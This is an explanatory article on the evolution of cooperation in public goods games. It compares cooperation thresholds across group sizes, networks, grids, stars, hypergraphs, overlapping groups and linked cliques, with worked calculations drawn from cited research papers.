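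The data don't include who did the work on each paper or what it was worth to its authors. To estimate r from the number of authors, the researchers assumed that scientists had already sorted themselves into the best mix of team sizes, which makes r for each size proportional to that size's share of memberships. They also assumed that cooperators and defectors earn the same on average, which sets the constant of proportionality at 1/Σ p_g².

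Suppose that 50% of a journal's authorships are on two-author papers, 30% on three-author papers and 20% on four-author papers. The constant is then 1/0.38 = 2.63, and r is 1.32 for two authors, 0.79 for three and 0.53 for four. Two is the "best" size because it has the largest share of authorships.

With this method, r peaked at three authors in *Physical Review Letters* and at five in *Physical Review Applied*. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues took this as a sign that larger collaborations are more beneficial in applied topics, but they had only 327 papers from *Physical Review Applied*, against 113,674 from *Physical Review Letters*. In the society's earliest journal, from the start of the twentieth century, r peaked at a single author.

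These figures describe how physicists publish, and they estimate synergy only if the sorting assumption is right. Team sizes could also reflect the cost of equipment, funding rules or the habit of adding a supervisor's name, and any of these would raise the method's estimate of r. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is a limitation and suggest testing it with models in which the groups themselves evolve. They also concede that real authors don't divide neatly into cooperators and defectors.

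Even if the assumption holds, the best team size depends on whether we maximize r or R. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues fitted each journal's r with the curve αg^β e^(−γ(g−1)), in which β measures the benefits of size and γ the difficulty of coordinating more people. The curve peaks at g = β/γ, which is 2.6 for *Physical Review Letters*. Since R is g times r, it peaks at (β + 1)/γ, or 5.6. Members would have the least reason to slack off in a team of about three, but if nobody slacked off, each would earn the most in a team of five or six. For *Physical Review Applied* the two sizes are 5.4 and 7.0. The figures for *Physical Review Letters* are less reliable, because the curve fits that journal worse than it fits eleven of the other twelve.

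## What happens when groups are formed from neighbours on a network?

On a network, people play with and copy only their neighbours, which gives cooperators some protection from defectors that they lack in a well-mixed population. Each time someone copies a neighbour, the two end up with the same strategy. After many updates, people's neighbours mostly share their strategy, so cooperators receive more help.

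### The rule for pairs

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, calculated how much this protection is worth in the donation game. A cooperator pays c for each of her neighbours, and each neighbour receives b. Defectors pay nothing and give nothing. Under weak selection and death-birth updating, in a population much larger than the number of neighbours k, evolution favours cooperation when

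b/c > k.

Suppose someone dies, and a cooperator and a defector among the neighbours compete for the empty place. The cooperator has helped all k of her neighbours, at a total cost of ck. Because strategies cluster, she also has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector has, and receives b from that neighbour. Her average payoff is therefore higher than the defector's by b − ck. With b = 5 and c = 1, it is higher by 1 if everyone has four neighbours and lower by 3 if everyone has eight. Each additional neighbour adds to her cost, but clustering still gives her only one extra cooperating neighbour on average.

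The derivation is approximate, except on a ring, where an exact calculation gives b/c > 2. Ohtsuki and colleagues checked it with a million simulations per setting on several kinds of network. Cooperators needed a slightly higher b/c than the rule predicts, and the gap shrank as the population grew from 100 to 500.

The ratio b/c in this rule differs from the multiplication factor R because a donor gets nothing back in a donation game, while a contributor to a two-player public goods game gets back half of what her contribution produces. With R = 1.6, a contribution of 1 gives the partner 0.8 at a net cost of 0.2 to the contributor, which is equivalent to a donation game with b/c = 4. The rule b/c > k therefore becomes R > 2k/(k + 1), so R must exceed 1.6 with four neighbours and 1.78 with eight.

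### Everyone hosts a game

Researchers usually turn a network into groups by having each player host a public goods game with all of her neighbours. On a regular network, where every player has k neighbours, the group size is g = k + 1. When k = 4, for example, each player hosts one five-player game, joins the four that her neighbours host, and makes the same choice in all five.

Li, Wu and Wang (2014), in *Cooperation with both synergistic and local interactions*, derived the threshold for this arrangement, again under weak selection and death-birth updating in a large population:

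R* = (k + 1)²/(k + 3).

With four neighbours, the threshold R* is 3.57, which is a return per member, r, of 0.71. With eight neighbours, R* is 7.36 and r is 0.82. Both values of R* are below the well-mixed thresholds of 5 and 9, so the network helps cooperators. It helps them less in larger groups, since the threshold rises in both R and r.

Counting contributions explains the formula. Suppose again that a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty place, with k = 4 and c = 1. The cooperator contributes 5 in total, one to each of her games. Her games contain on average seven more contributions than the defector's. Five of these are her own, and the other two come from her extra cooperating neighbour, who shares two games with her, one hosted by each of them. Differences among players further away cancel out. Each contribution is worth R/5 to her, so she earns more than the defector when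 7R/5 > 5, or R > 3.57.

With eight neighbours, her games contain eleven more contributions, but nine are her own and still only two come from the extra neighbour. Those two are the only help she gets from the network, and in larger groups they have to offset a larger total contribution of her own.

This calculation assumes that a player's neighbours are not neighbours of each other. In most real networks, many of them are. Wang and Su derive a more general threshold for regular networks,

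R* = g²/((g − 2)C + g + 2),

where C is the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of a player's neighbours who are neighbours themselves. *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection* (2023) contains an equivalent formula. If C is zero, it reduces to the rule of Li and colleagues. When C is above zero, cooperators do better, because linked neighbours share more games.

Clustering makes a large difference on a square grid. If each player's neighbours are the four players next to her, C is zero. If they are all eight players around her, 12 of the 28 pairs of neighbours are also neighbours of each other, so C is 3/7. The table gives the formula's results for this grid, for grids where each group is a block of 5 × 5 or 7 × 7 players, and for networks with the same group sizes but no clustering.

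| Group size (g) | R* without triangles | r* without triangles | R* on a square grid | r* on a square grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.57 | 0.71 | 3.57 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 7.36 | 0.82 | 5.79 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 23.1 | 0.93 | 16.0 | 0.64 |
| 49 | 47.1 | 0.96 | 31.4 | 0.64 |

On the grid, r* falls between groups of five and nine and then hardly changes. Larger groups raise R* on both networks, whereas r* alone would suggest that they help cooperation on one and hurt it on the other.

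### Groups of hundreds on a square grid

These formulas hold for weak selection. Physicists have mostly simulated stronger selection, on a square grid with groups of five. According to *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, cooperators in these simulations survive above R = 3.74 and eliminate defectors above 5.49. The well-mixed threshold is 5, so the grid helps cooperators survive below that threshold and defectors survive above it.

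Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, compared groups of five with pairs on the same grid. In groups of five, cooperators survived at a lower r but needed a slightly higher r to take over completely. They argue that this is partly because a shared game connects players who have no direct link. A player's four neighbours on the grid are not neighbours of each other, but they all play in the game she hosts.

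Szolnoki and Perc then increased the group size from 5 to 445. Their groups are roughly circular patches of the grid, and each player belongs to as many groups as a group has members. At each step, a random player compares her total payoff from all her games with one other player's, and is more likely to copy someone who earned more. Selection is strong. In groups of five, she has an 88% chance of copying someone whose total is 1 higher than hers.

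In one version of the game, a player could copy only her four nearest neighbours. In another, she could copy anyone in the group she hosts, and in a third, anyone in any of her groups. In all three, the threshold for cooperators' survival fell as groups grew, and it fell most when players copied only their nearest neighbours.

This threshold is the return per member, although the paper labels its graph "critical multiplication factor". The threshold in R rises steeply with group size.

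Szolnoki and Perc suggest that their result may help explain why cooperation survives in tax, health insurance and pension systems even when the benefits of large-scale collaboration are "relatively modest". But at r = 0.24 in a group of 301, each unit contributed produces about 72, so the benefits look modest only in the units they use.

Their results also give no sign, in either unit, that very large groups behave like a well-mixed population, in which the threshold would be r = 1. The review *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (2026) cites the result in this more careful form.

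### Playing with some people and copying others

A rough calculation shows why large patches help cooperators at a given r. Suppose cooperators occupy the left half of the grid and defectors the right half, with a straight border between them. In groups of five, a cooperator on the border plays five games containing 18 contributions in total, and the defector facing her plays five containing 7. The cooperator contributes 5 of her own, so she earns more than the defector if 18r − 5 > 7r, or r > 0.45.

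A group of 301 is a patch about 20 players across. Moving one step from the defectors' side to the cooperators' side adds about 17 contributions to the average game, and each game costs a cooperator 1, so a cooperator on the border earns more if r is above about 0.06. In terms of R, the two break-even points are 2.3 and 18. The number of added contributions grows with the width of the patch, which grows only with the square root of the group size, so larger groups lower the break-even r but raise the break-even R.

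The thresholds in the simulations are higher than these, partly because real borders are ragged and partly because a player who can copy distant players may copy a defector from well beyond the border. The calculation requires the cooperator and the defector to be next to each other yet collect payoffs from a wide area.

Szolnoki and Perc tested this split between the people one plays with and the people one copies by letting each player collect payoffs only from the game she hosts. When she could still copy anyone in any of her groups, and so copied from a wider area than she played in, the threshold in r no longer fell steadily as groups grew. It reached a minimum at an intermediate group size and then rose, but stayed below its small-group level of about 0.92.

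They conclude that cooperation benefits when players collect payoffs from people they don't copy. This makes sense, because helping a potential rival offsets part of the benefit of contributing. However, the split doesn't help in every game. They point out that earlier work on two-player games found that cooperators do worse when there is less overlap between the people players interact with and the people they copy.

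In large groups, cooperators can also die out after spreading through most of the grid, as they did in groups of 445 at r = 0.6. In groups of five, a losing population of cooperators shrinks steadily instead. A defector deep among other defectors earns almost nothing, so large areas of defectors collapse quickly. But cooperators then surround the few defectors who survive. In a group of 301, a lone defector earns nearly 1 more per game than the cooperators next to her, because she benefits from almost exactly the same contributions but makes none herself. Her neighbours copy her, and defection spreads again.

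A simulation that stopped early, or used a grid so small that the last defector died by chance, could make large groups look safer than they are. Szolnoki and Perc used grids of up to 1,600 × 1,600 players and ran them for up to ten million rounds of updating.

### A star with a very large group

Wang and Su extended the theory to networks on which people have different numbers of neighbours, and so play in groups of different sizes. One example is the star, in which a central hub is linked to every "leaf" and the leaves have no other links. With 1,000 leaves, the hub hosts a game of 1,001 players and each leaf hosts a game of two. Under death-birth updating, the threshold R* is exactly 4, whether the star has ten leaves or a million.

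When a leaf dies, only the hub can replace it, so payoffs matter only when the hub dies and the leaves compete to replace it. A cooperating leaf has contributed 2, one to each of its games. Every leaf gets an equal share of its contribution to the hub's game, so that contribution gives it no advantage over the other leaves. Its contribution to its own game returns R/2 to the leaf and R/2 to the hub, which isn't competing. The cooperating leaf therefore earns more than a defecting one if R/2 > 2, or R > 4. Wang and Su summarise this threshold as 2 × 2, the number of games each leaf plays times the number of players in the game it hosts.

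The size of the hub's game makes no difference because the game only adds to what a leaf contributes. A leaf would need R > 2 without that game, which makes it contribute twice for the same advantage. The result shows that one huge group need not raise the threshold if everyone in it also plays in a small group with a good return, but it doesn't show that the huge group helps cooperation.

The star is also a weak example of evolution overcoming selfishness. For a total contribution of 2, a leaf gets back R/2 from its own game and R/(n + 1) from the hub's game. With 1,000 leaves, a selfish leaf would contribute to both games whenever R is above 3.99, which is very close to the evolutionary threshold. With two leaves, a selfish leaf would contribute to both whenever R is above 2.4, but evolution still selects against cooperation up to R = 4.

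Wang and Su conclude that stars can favour cooperation more than regular networks do, because the threshold R* is 4 on the star and 5.79 on the square grid with groups of nine. But people on a large star have only about two neighbours on average, and on a ring, where everyone has exactly two, R* is 1.8.

Linking the hubs of two large stars lowers R* under death-birth updating to 20/11, or about 1.8, a value at which a leaf still reduces its own payoff by contributing. Leaves copy their own hub, so each star tends towards a single strategy. A hub among cooperating leaves earns about R − 1 per game, while a hub among defecting leaves earns nothing. The link lets one hub's strategy replace the other's, so this difference favours the cooperative star.

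Wang and Su examined all 12,111 possible networks of three to eight players and found that the threshold R for cooperation is 30 or less on about 99% of them. Only the complete network, in which all players are neighbours, never favours cooperation. However, 30 is a generous limit, because no group has more than eight members, so the game is no longer a dilemma above R = 8.

Their results for real networks are less favourable to cooperation. One of the four networks represents alliances among 16 tribes in New Guinea. Each tribe has 7.25 neighbours on average, so groups have about eight members. R* is between about 13 and 17, depending on the copying rule and on whether players add up or average their payoffs. It would be about 16 in a well-mixed population of 16 with groups of that size, so the network does little or nothing to help cooperation. Wang and Su acknowledge that networks alone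 cannot fully explain cooperation in such societies.

### Who is actually in the group?

All these results depend on the assumption that everyone hosts a game with all of her neighbours, because the network doesn't show who meets as a group.

The six musicians from the earlier example play in a trio (A, B and C), a duo (C and D) and a quartet (C, D, E and F). If we link every two people who play together and then let everyone host a game with their neighbours, we get six groups instead of three. A and B each host a copy of the trio, and D, E and F each host a copy of the quartet. C hosts a group of all six musicians, who never all play together, and nobody hosts the duo.

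Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, give a similar example, in which forming groups from neighbours turns four real groups into six. They add that under the hosting rule, a person with hundreds of contacts hosts a group of hundreds. In reality, people tend to work in groups of similar size however many people they work with overall.

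The error can change the results. *Evolutionary Games defined at the Network Mesoscale* (2010) compared the two approaches on a network of scientific collaborations. In one version, each paper's authors formed a group, and in the other, each scientist hosted a game with all of their co-authors. Cooperation was higher with the real groups, and Perc and colleagues report that this held for different copying rules and different ways of setting cooperators' contributions.

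Battiston and colleagues attribute the difference to scientists who took part in only one collaboration. Someone who wrote a single paper with four co-authors belongs to one group of five, but under the hosting rule the same person plays five games, some of them larger because they include the co-authors' other collaborators.

The hosting rule can also help cooperators because it makes groups overlap heavily. Two linked players always share at least two games, so the extra cooperating neighbour counts twice in the formula for R*. Perc and colleagues cite work by Jorge Peña and Yannick Rochat that identifies overlap as a key driver of cooperation. The overlap from the hosting rule helps explain why earlier simulations found so much cooperation on networks with hubs.

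The hosting rule also makes it hard to isolate the effect of group size. On a regular network, a player with k neighbours belongs to k + 1 groups, each with k + 1 members. Going from four neighbours to eight raises both the size of her groups and the number she belongs to from five to nine, and doubles the number of people she can copy. The rise in R* from 3.57 to 7.36 could be due to any of these three changes.

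## Do groups modelled as hyperedges make cooperation easier?

In a hypergraph, the modeller chooses who meets as a group, so group size need not depend on the number of neighbours. Guo and colleagues use this freedom to build a general theory in which each hyperedge is one public goods game and each player adds up the payoffs from their games. Under death-birth updating, players are more likely to copy neighbours with whom they share more groups.

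They report that the threshold for cooperation is lower in this model than in pairwise games or in groups that players host for their neighbours. Most of that advantage comes from their choice of comparison.

### Tracing strategies backwards

Guo and colleagues first turn the hypergraph into an ordinary network of who can copy whom, where each link's weight is the number of groups the two people share. Among the six musicians from the earlier example, the link between C and D has weight 2 and every other link has weight 1. If payoffs had no effect, C would copy D one time in three and each of A, B, E and F one time in six.

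Their general threshold is

R* = Σ π_i p⁽²⁾_ij d_j η_ij / (Σ π_i p⁽²⁾_ik s_kj η_ij − Σ π_i s_ij η_ij),

where each sum runs over all the people named in its subscripts. The symbols mean the following:

- π_i is the reproductive value of person i, the chance that her strategy would eventually take over if payoffs had no effect. It is 30% for C and 10% for A.
- p⁽²⁾_ij is the chance of getting from i to j in two steps on the copying network.
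- d_j is the number of games j pays into.
- s_ij is the share of j's contributions that reaches i, added up over the groups they have in common. D gets half of what C's contribution to the duo produces and a quarter of what her contribution to the quartet produces, so s is 0.75.
- η_ij is the coalescence time of i and j.

Everyone copied their current strategy from someone else, who had copied it in turn. If we trace these chains of copying back from two people, each chain is a random walk on the network, and the coalescence time is the expected number of steps before the two walks meet. Beyond the meeting point the two people have the same history, so a short coalescence time means that they usually share a strategy. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, used these times to solve the problem for games between pairs. They showed that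 η_ij equals the expected total time during which i and j have different strategies.

A and B play only in the trio with C. Whichever of them copied most recently was equally likely to have copied the other or C. If it was the other, their walks have met, so η_AB = 1 + η_AC/2. Each pair of people has an equation like this. Solving them together gives meeting times of 3.3 steps for A and B, 3.8 for C and D, and 6.8 for A and E, who never play together. The walks of C and D take longer to meet than those of A and B, even though C and D share two groups, because C has four other people to copy.

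The two-step probabilities appear because neighbours competing for an empty place are two steps apart through that place. Allen and colleagues explain that, in the pairwise case, a cooperator has to earn more on average than a random person two steps away.

The numerator is her extra cost. A rival who also cooperates pays too, so the cost handicaps her only while the two have different strategies, which η measures. The denominator is her extra benefit, which compares how closely she is related, through copying, to her own groupmates and to the rival's. If her own groupmates are more like her than the rival's are, the denominator is positive and a high enough R will favour cooperation.

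For the musicians, R* is 3.35. Once R passes 3, A, B, C and D would each gain from contributing to all of their own games. But between 3 and 3.35, evolution still selects against cooperators because, in a population of six, most of the people they help are also their rivals.

### One extra contribution

The threshold becomes much simpler when the population is large, everyone belongs to d groups, every group has g members and no two people share more than one group. Guo and colleagues find that evolution then favours cooperation when

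R > dg/(d + 1).

With three groups of four per player, the threshold is 3.

Counting contributions explains this rule too. Suppose c = 1, and a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty place. The cooperator contributes 3, one to each of her games. On average, her games contain four more contributions than the defector's, three from her and one from the extra cooperating neighbour that clustering gives her. Each contribution is worth R/4 to her, so she earns more than the defector if 4R/4 > 3. The extra neighbour counted twice under the hosting rule because two linked players always shared two games, but here they share only one.

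Guo and colleagues also follow the share of cooperators in an infinite population with these group sizes. At R = 3.3, cooperators take over from any mixed starting point, and at R = 2.7, defectors do.

### Pairs in disguise

The same rule follows from the pairwise rule, b/c > k, with no theory of groups at all.

As with Vera's four gifts of 0.6, a contribution to a linear game has the same effect on payoffs as a separate donation to each of the g − 1 partners. The contributor's net cost, c − Rc/g, divides among those donations, so each has

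- benefit: Rc/g
- cost: (c − Rc/g)/(g − 1).

She has k = d(g − 1) partners in all. Putting these values into b/c > k gives

(g − 1)(Rc/g)/(c − Rc/g) > d(g − 1).

The factor g − 1 cancels, which leaves Rc/g > d(c − Rc/g), or R > dg/(d + 1).

In the example with three groups of four and R = 3, each partner receives 0.75 and the contributor loses 0.25, or 0.083 per partner. The benefit-to-cost ratio is therefore 9, which equals her number of partners, so she is exactly at the pairwise threshold.

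A linear public goods game on a hypergraph is therefore equivalent to a set of pairwise games. Sheng and colleagues make the same point about a donation game on hypergraphs, and they treat their result for it as a consistency check on their method. Their method tracks the make-up of whole groups, whereas Guo and colleagues track pairs of neighbours. For the linear public goods game, both methods give thresholds of 2d/(d + 1) in groups of two and 3d/(d + 1) in groups of three. Tracking whole groups changes the result only when the payoffs are nonlinear.

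Guo and colleagues also give a version for other networks. If B is the b/c ratio that cooperators need in a donation game on the copying network, then in groups of g they need

R* = gB/(g − 1 + B).

This is the substitution above with B in place of k. In groups of four, B = 9 gives 3 and B = 100 gives 3.88.

R* never passes 4, however large B becomes. This ceiling is the point at which R equals the group size and contributing stops being a sacrifice. Guo and colleagues see it as an advantage of higher-order interactions, which they say mitigate the harm that additional neighbours do to cooperation, but games between pairs can have a ceiling too. In a two-player public goods game the threshold is 2k/(k + 1), which never passes 2 however many neighbours people have. In the donation game the threshold grows without limit. Sheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the share of her own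 contribution that a player always keeps in a public goods game.

### Nine neighbours, three thresholds

Guo and colleagues compared three ways of playing on four small hypergraphs, and the hyperedge version had the lowest threshold on each. The approximate rules give the same ranking. For example, someone in three groups of four has nine neighbours (k = 9). The threshold is 3 with one game per hyperedge, and (k + 1)²/(k + 3) = 8.33 if everyone hosts a game for all of their neighbours. If people donate separately to each neighbour, b/c has to exceed 9.

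The threshold of 9 is for the donation game, in which cooperators get back none of what they contribute. Contributors to a public goods game recover a share, which Wang and Su call "self-reciprocity". They find a similar gap between the two kinds of game and attribute it to how benefits and costs enter the payoffs. If the nine pairs play two-player public goods games instead, R* is 1.8, which is lower than the threshold in groups of four.

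The 8.33 is for groups of ten, so it mostly reflects group size. It is also too high for this population. Her three neighbours in each group of four play with one another, so 9 of the 36 pairs among her neighbours are linked. Wang and Su's formula accounts for this clustering and gives 7.14.

The table puts all three arrangements in the same game.

| How a player meets her nine neighbours | Games per player | Group size (g) | R* | r* |
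|---|---|---|---|---|
| In nine pairs | 9 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| In three groups of four | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| In ten groups of ten, one hosted by each neighbour and one by herself | 10 | 10 | 7.14 | 0.71 |

Cooperation is easiest in pairs and hardest in the hosted groups when judged by R, but the order reverses when judged by the return per member. Hyperedges come in the middle on both measures, so this comparison gives no evidence that they make cooperation easier in themselves.

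The advantage of hypergraphs here is accuracy rather than easier cooperation. If people actually meet in fours, the right threshold is 3, because 7.14 applies to games of ten, which they don't play.

The same caution applies to comparisons on real data. In *Evolutionary game on any hypergraph*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2024) calculated thresholds for four real hypergraphs and for each one reduced to an ordinary network on which everyone hosts a game. The thresholds were much higher on the networks, and they concluded that higher-order interactions typically promote cooperation. But someone who belongs to several small groups hosts one large group in the reduced version, so this too compares small groups with large ones.

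### Changing one thing at a time

Under the hosting rule, group size and the number of groups per player always changed together, but on a hypergraph we can change them separately. When each player belongs to five groups of five, the rule dg/(d + 1), where d is the number of groups per player and g is group size, gives a threshold of 4.17. Raising only the number of groups to nine gives 4.5, raising only the group size to nine gives 7.5, and raising both gives 8.1. Most of the increase comes from group size.

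This separation is not perfect, because the number of people a player can copy, d(g − 1), rises with either change. Still, Guo and colleagues point out that R* rises in proportion to group size but levels off as people join more groups. For a fixed number of groups per player, the network lowers the well-mixed threshold by the same fraction at every group size. With three groups per player the reduction is a quarter, so R* is 1.5 in pairs, 3 in groups of four, 7.5 in groups of ten and 75 in groups of a hundred.

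As in Sheng and colleagues' model, the threshold for r does not depend on group size. It is r* = d/(d + 1), which is 0.75 in all four cases. So for the linear game, the model of Guo and colleagues agrees with the standard result in a well-mixed population that larger groups make cooperation harder if R is constant and make no difference if r is constant.

A third possibility is to hold the number of neighbours fixed and divide the same people into fewer, larger groups. Someone with twelve neighbours could meet them in any of these ways:

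| Groups per player (d) | Group size (g) | R* | r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.85 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.57 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 7 | 4.67 | 0.67 |

Now larger groups lower the threshold in r, because players belong to fewer of them. With c = 1, a player in two groups of seven gives up 2(1 − r) by contributing, while a player in twelve pairs gives up 12(1 − r). Both gain r from the one extra cooperating neighbour, so the player in fewer groups needs a lower r to benefit from contributing. The threshold in R still rises with group size.

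### Groups that share members

In the cases discussed so far, no two people share more than one group. Real groups overlap more. Colleagues on one committee often sit together on another, and members of a choir may also run its fundraising.

Guo and colleagues examined overlap between groups by arranging 100 people in a ring, with everyone in four groups of four. In one version, each group is four people in a row (persons 1 to 4, then 2 to 5, and so on round the ring), so neighbours share three groups. In another, the first group is persons 1, 2, 5 and 10, the next is 2, 3, 6 and 11, and so on, and no two people share more than one group. Two other arrangements have intermediate amounts of overlap.

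They use the Simpson degree, an effective number of neighbours that allows for some ties being stronger than others. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, explain it by imagining that someone picks a neighbour at random twice, each time with probability proportional to the strength of the tie. The Simpson degree is 1 divided by the chance that she picks the same neighbour both times. It equals the number of neighbours if all ties are equally strong, and is lower otherwise.

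In the ring where each group is four people in a row, each person has six neighbours. She shares three groups with each of the two nearest, two groups with each of the next two, and one with each of the two furthest. That makes twelve ties, counting one for each shared group, so the chance of picking the same neighbour twice when drawing two ties at random, with replacement, is 2(3² + 2² + 1²)/12² = 19.4%. The Simpson degree is the inverse of this, 5.14.

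| First group on the ring | Neighbours | Simpson degree | R* | r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 5.14 | 2.61 | 0.65 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 8 | 7.2 | 2.93 | 0.73 |
| 1, 2, 4, 6 | 10 | 9 | 3.13 | 0.78 |
| 1, 2, 5, 10 | 12 | 12 | 3.35 | 0.84 |

In each row, everyone plays four games, each with four players, so the 22% reduction in the threshold comes from overlap alone. In a very large population, the threshold in the last row would be 3.2, as the simple rule predicts, so a ring of 100 comes close to that value.

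Overlap helps because the people most likely to copy you are those with whom you share the most groups. Once someone copies a cooperator, their contributions benefit the cooperator they copied in every group the two share. On average, a cooperator's games contain about 2.3 more contributions from others than a competing defector's games in the first row of the table, and about one more in the last row. The cooperator's own four contributions cost the same in both cases, so she needs a lower return from each in the first row.

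Allen and colleagues found the same effect in pairwise games, and concluded that cooperation does best in societies with strong ties between pairs. Suppose everyone has ten neighbours and spends ten times as much time with one of them as with each of the others. In a large population, cooperators then need a b/c ratio of about 3.3, compared with 10 when all ten ties are equal.

The effect depends on people copying those they play with most, and on how many neighbours a player considers before she copies one. Lin, Zhou and Fang (2026) show in *Structure-aware imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* that the threshold for the linear game shifts when a player consults only a few people from some of her groups.

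Guo and colleagues then randomly swapped up to half of the memberships between groups in the rings, keeping everyone in four groups of four. In the three rings with overlap, the swaps raised each person's number of neighbours to about 11.5. In the ring without overlap, they created a little overlap and so reduced the number of neighbours. In both cases the threshold tended to follow the Simpson degree. They conclude that the threshold without overlap, 3.35, is the highest for any arrangement with these group sizes and memberships, so any R above it favours cooperation in all such arrangements.

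Wang and colleagues also calculate that the critical R falls as overlap rises, using a different measure of overlap. Their measure is 1/g when overlapping groups share only one member and 1 when they have exactly the same members. On the four rings, it ranges from 0.25 to 0.58. Battiston and colleagues compare the role of overlap with that of triangles on an ordinary network, which lower the threshold under the hosting rule.

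Overlap can outweigh a small difference in group size. If the 100 people on the ring play in rows of five instead of four, R* rises from 2.61 to 3.27, which is still below the 3.35 for groups of four without overlap. Someone who compared only the overlapping groups of five with the non-overlapping groups of four might conclude that larger groups help cooperation even at constant R, but the difference comes from how often the same people meet.

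Overlap can lower the threshold only so far. Two people can share at most all d of their groups, so the Simpson degree can't fall below g − 1. In a large population, substituting g − 1 for B gives R* = g/2. Cooperators therefore need an R of at least half the group size however much the groups overlap, and less than the full group size when they don't overlap. This means a group of five can have a lower threshold than a group of four, but a group of eight or more can't.

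## When separate groups are linked, does a larger group size help?

The result that Guo and colleagues call "not consistent" with earlier work comes from a different kind of population, where most people belong to only one group and a few links join the groups. These links help cooperators, sometimes a great deal, but larger groups still need a higher R.

When the whole population is one group, evolution doesn't favour cooperation however high R is, because a cooperator helps all her rivals as much as herself. If there is a second group, she also has rivals she doesn't help.

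### Joining uncooperative societies

In *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018) worked this out for the donation game under death-birth updating and weak selection, averaging each player's payoffs over her neighbours.

The analysis starts with a clique, a network in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Evolution never favours cooperation in a clique. For ten people the critical b/c is −9, so evolution would favour giving up 1 to take more than 9 from someone else.

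Now take two cliques of ten and add one link, between a member of the first and a member of the second. The critical ratio becomes positive, so cooperation is possible in principle, but b has to be almost 100 times c. For cliques of n people, the ratio is close to n². Fotouhi and colleagues then tried putting "brokers" between the cliques, meaning outsiders who are linked to one member of a clique or to another broker. Their formulas give these values for cliques of 100:

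| Way of joining cliques of 100 | b/c needed |
|---|---|
| No link | none is enough |
| One link between two cliques | about 10,000 |
| One broker between two cliques | about 4,030 |
| Two brokers in a chain between two cliques | about 360 |
| One broker linked to five cliques | about 161 |
| One broker linked to ten cliques | about 123 |

The paper is known for the contrast between the first row and the rest. Martin Nowak, one of the researchers, explained in Harvard Gazette's *Correcting a lack of cooperation* (2018) that two dense clusters no longer form a dense structure when joined. Cooperators mostly help members of their own cluster, but some of their competition now comes from outside it.

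The effect also appeared in less regular networks. Fotouhi and colleagues generated four random networks, three of which favoured spite at any b/c, while the fourth needed a ratio of about 43 to favour cooperation. After they added a few random links between the four, the combined network needed a ratio of only about 14. They also split four real friendship networks (two school classes, a karate club and a high school) into communities, and in every case the whole network was better for cooperation than its parts.

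But clique size still matters. For two cliques joined by one link or one broker, the critical ratio grows with the square of clique size, and in the best designs it grows in proportion to clique size. Fotouhi and colleagues say this may not be good enough for very large networks, and they leave finding a design that avoids the growth to future work.

Stars are an exception. If the hubs of two equal stars are linked, b/c only has to exceed about 2.5, however many leaves the stars have. But every game on a star is between two people, so adding leaves makes the population larger but not the games.

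Cooperation in these models means only that members help one another. Nowak's example of a bad outcome was linking extremist groups to each other while they remain cut off from the rest of society, because they might then cooperate very well.

### One shared person or one extra group

Guo and colleagues compare two ways of linking groups that play the public goods game. Suppose a town has five choirs of ten singers, each with a kitty for sheet music. The choirs could overlap, with one person singing in all five and paying into all five kitties. Or each choir could send one delegate to a joint committee, which is an extra group with its own kitty.

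R is the same in every group, including the extra one, and players add up their payoffs. Putting groups of ten into Guo and colleagues' general formula, and counting the shared person as a member of every group, gives these thresholds:

| Number of groups of ten | R* with an extra group | R* with a shared person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.82 | 10.47 |
| 5 | 5.62 | 6.87 |
| 10 | 5.98 | 6.15 |
| 20 | 6.59 | 5.83 |

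The extra group does far better when there are two groups, and the shared person overtakes it between ten and twelve groups. Guo and colleagues describe the same general pattern, in which the extra group does better when each group has at least as many members as there are groups, and the shared person does better otherwise. They find little difference between the two designs when the groups are very large, even if there are more groups than members in each.

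The extra group has one member from each group, so its size equals the number of groups. The rule therefore means that the extra group should be no larger than the groups it joins. With two choirs, the committee has two members and is an ordinary link between two people. With twenty choirs, it has twenty members, and each delegate gets back only a twentieth of what her contribution to it produces.

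When there are few groups, linking them through an extra group works better than linking them through a shared person because it keeps them apart. Coalescence time measures this separation, and is short for people who usually share a strategy. With two choirs and a committee, it is about 16 steps for two ordinary members of the same choir and about 122 for members of different choirs. With a shared person, the times are about 15 and 31. She copies the second choir as often as the first, and members of both copy her, so the two choirs are nearly one mixed population. The threshold with a shared person is therefore 10.47, slightly worse than the 10 for random groups of ten in a very large population.

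More choirs help the shared-person design because candidates from every choir compete for the shared person's place when it falls vacant. A cooperator's rivals from her own choir have gained as much from her contribution as she has, but they make up a smaller share of all her rivals when there are more choirs. That share is nearly half with two choirs and only about one in twenty with twenty.

### Pairs

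For groups of two, the extra group is better only when there are two or three pairs, according to Guo and colleagues' formula, though they say it is always better. Pairs with one person in common form a star whose hub hosts no large game, so the threshold is always 2. With an extra group, the threshold is 1.60 for two pairs, 1.87 for three, 2.05 for four and 2.44 for ten, so sharing a person gives the lower threshold from four pairs on.

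The claim is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own condition, under which the shared person should win once there are many pairs. Notation may be part of the problem, because the paper first uses g_L for the number of groups and m_L for the number of members in each, then swaps them a few lines later. If the claim were about two groups of any size, rather than any number of pairs, the formula would support it for every size in the next table. But the paper describes the shared-person case as a star with a constant threshold, which fits only pairs.

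### The same R for a choir and a committee

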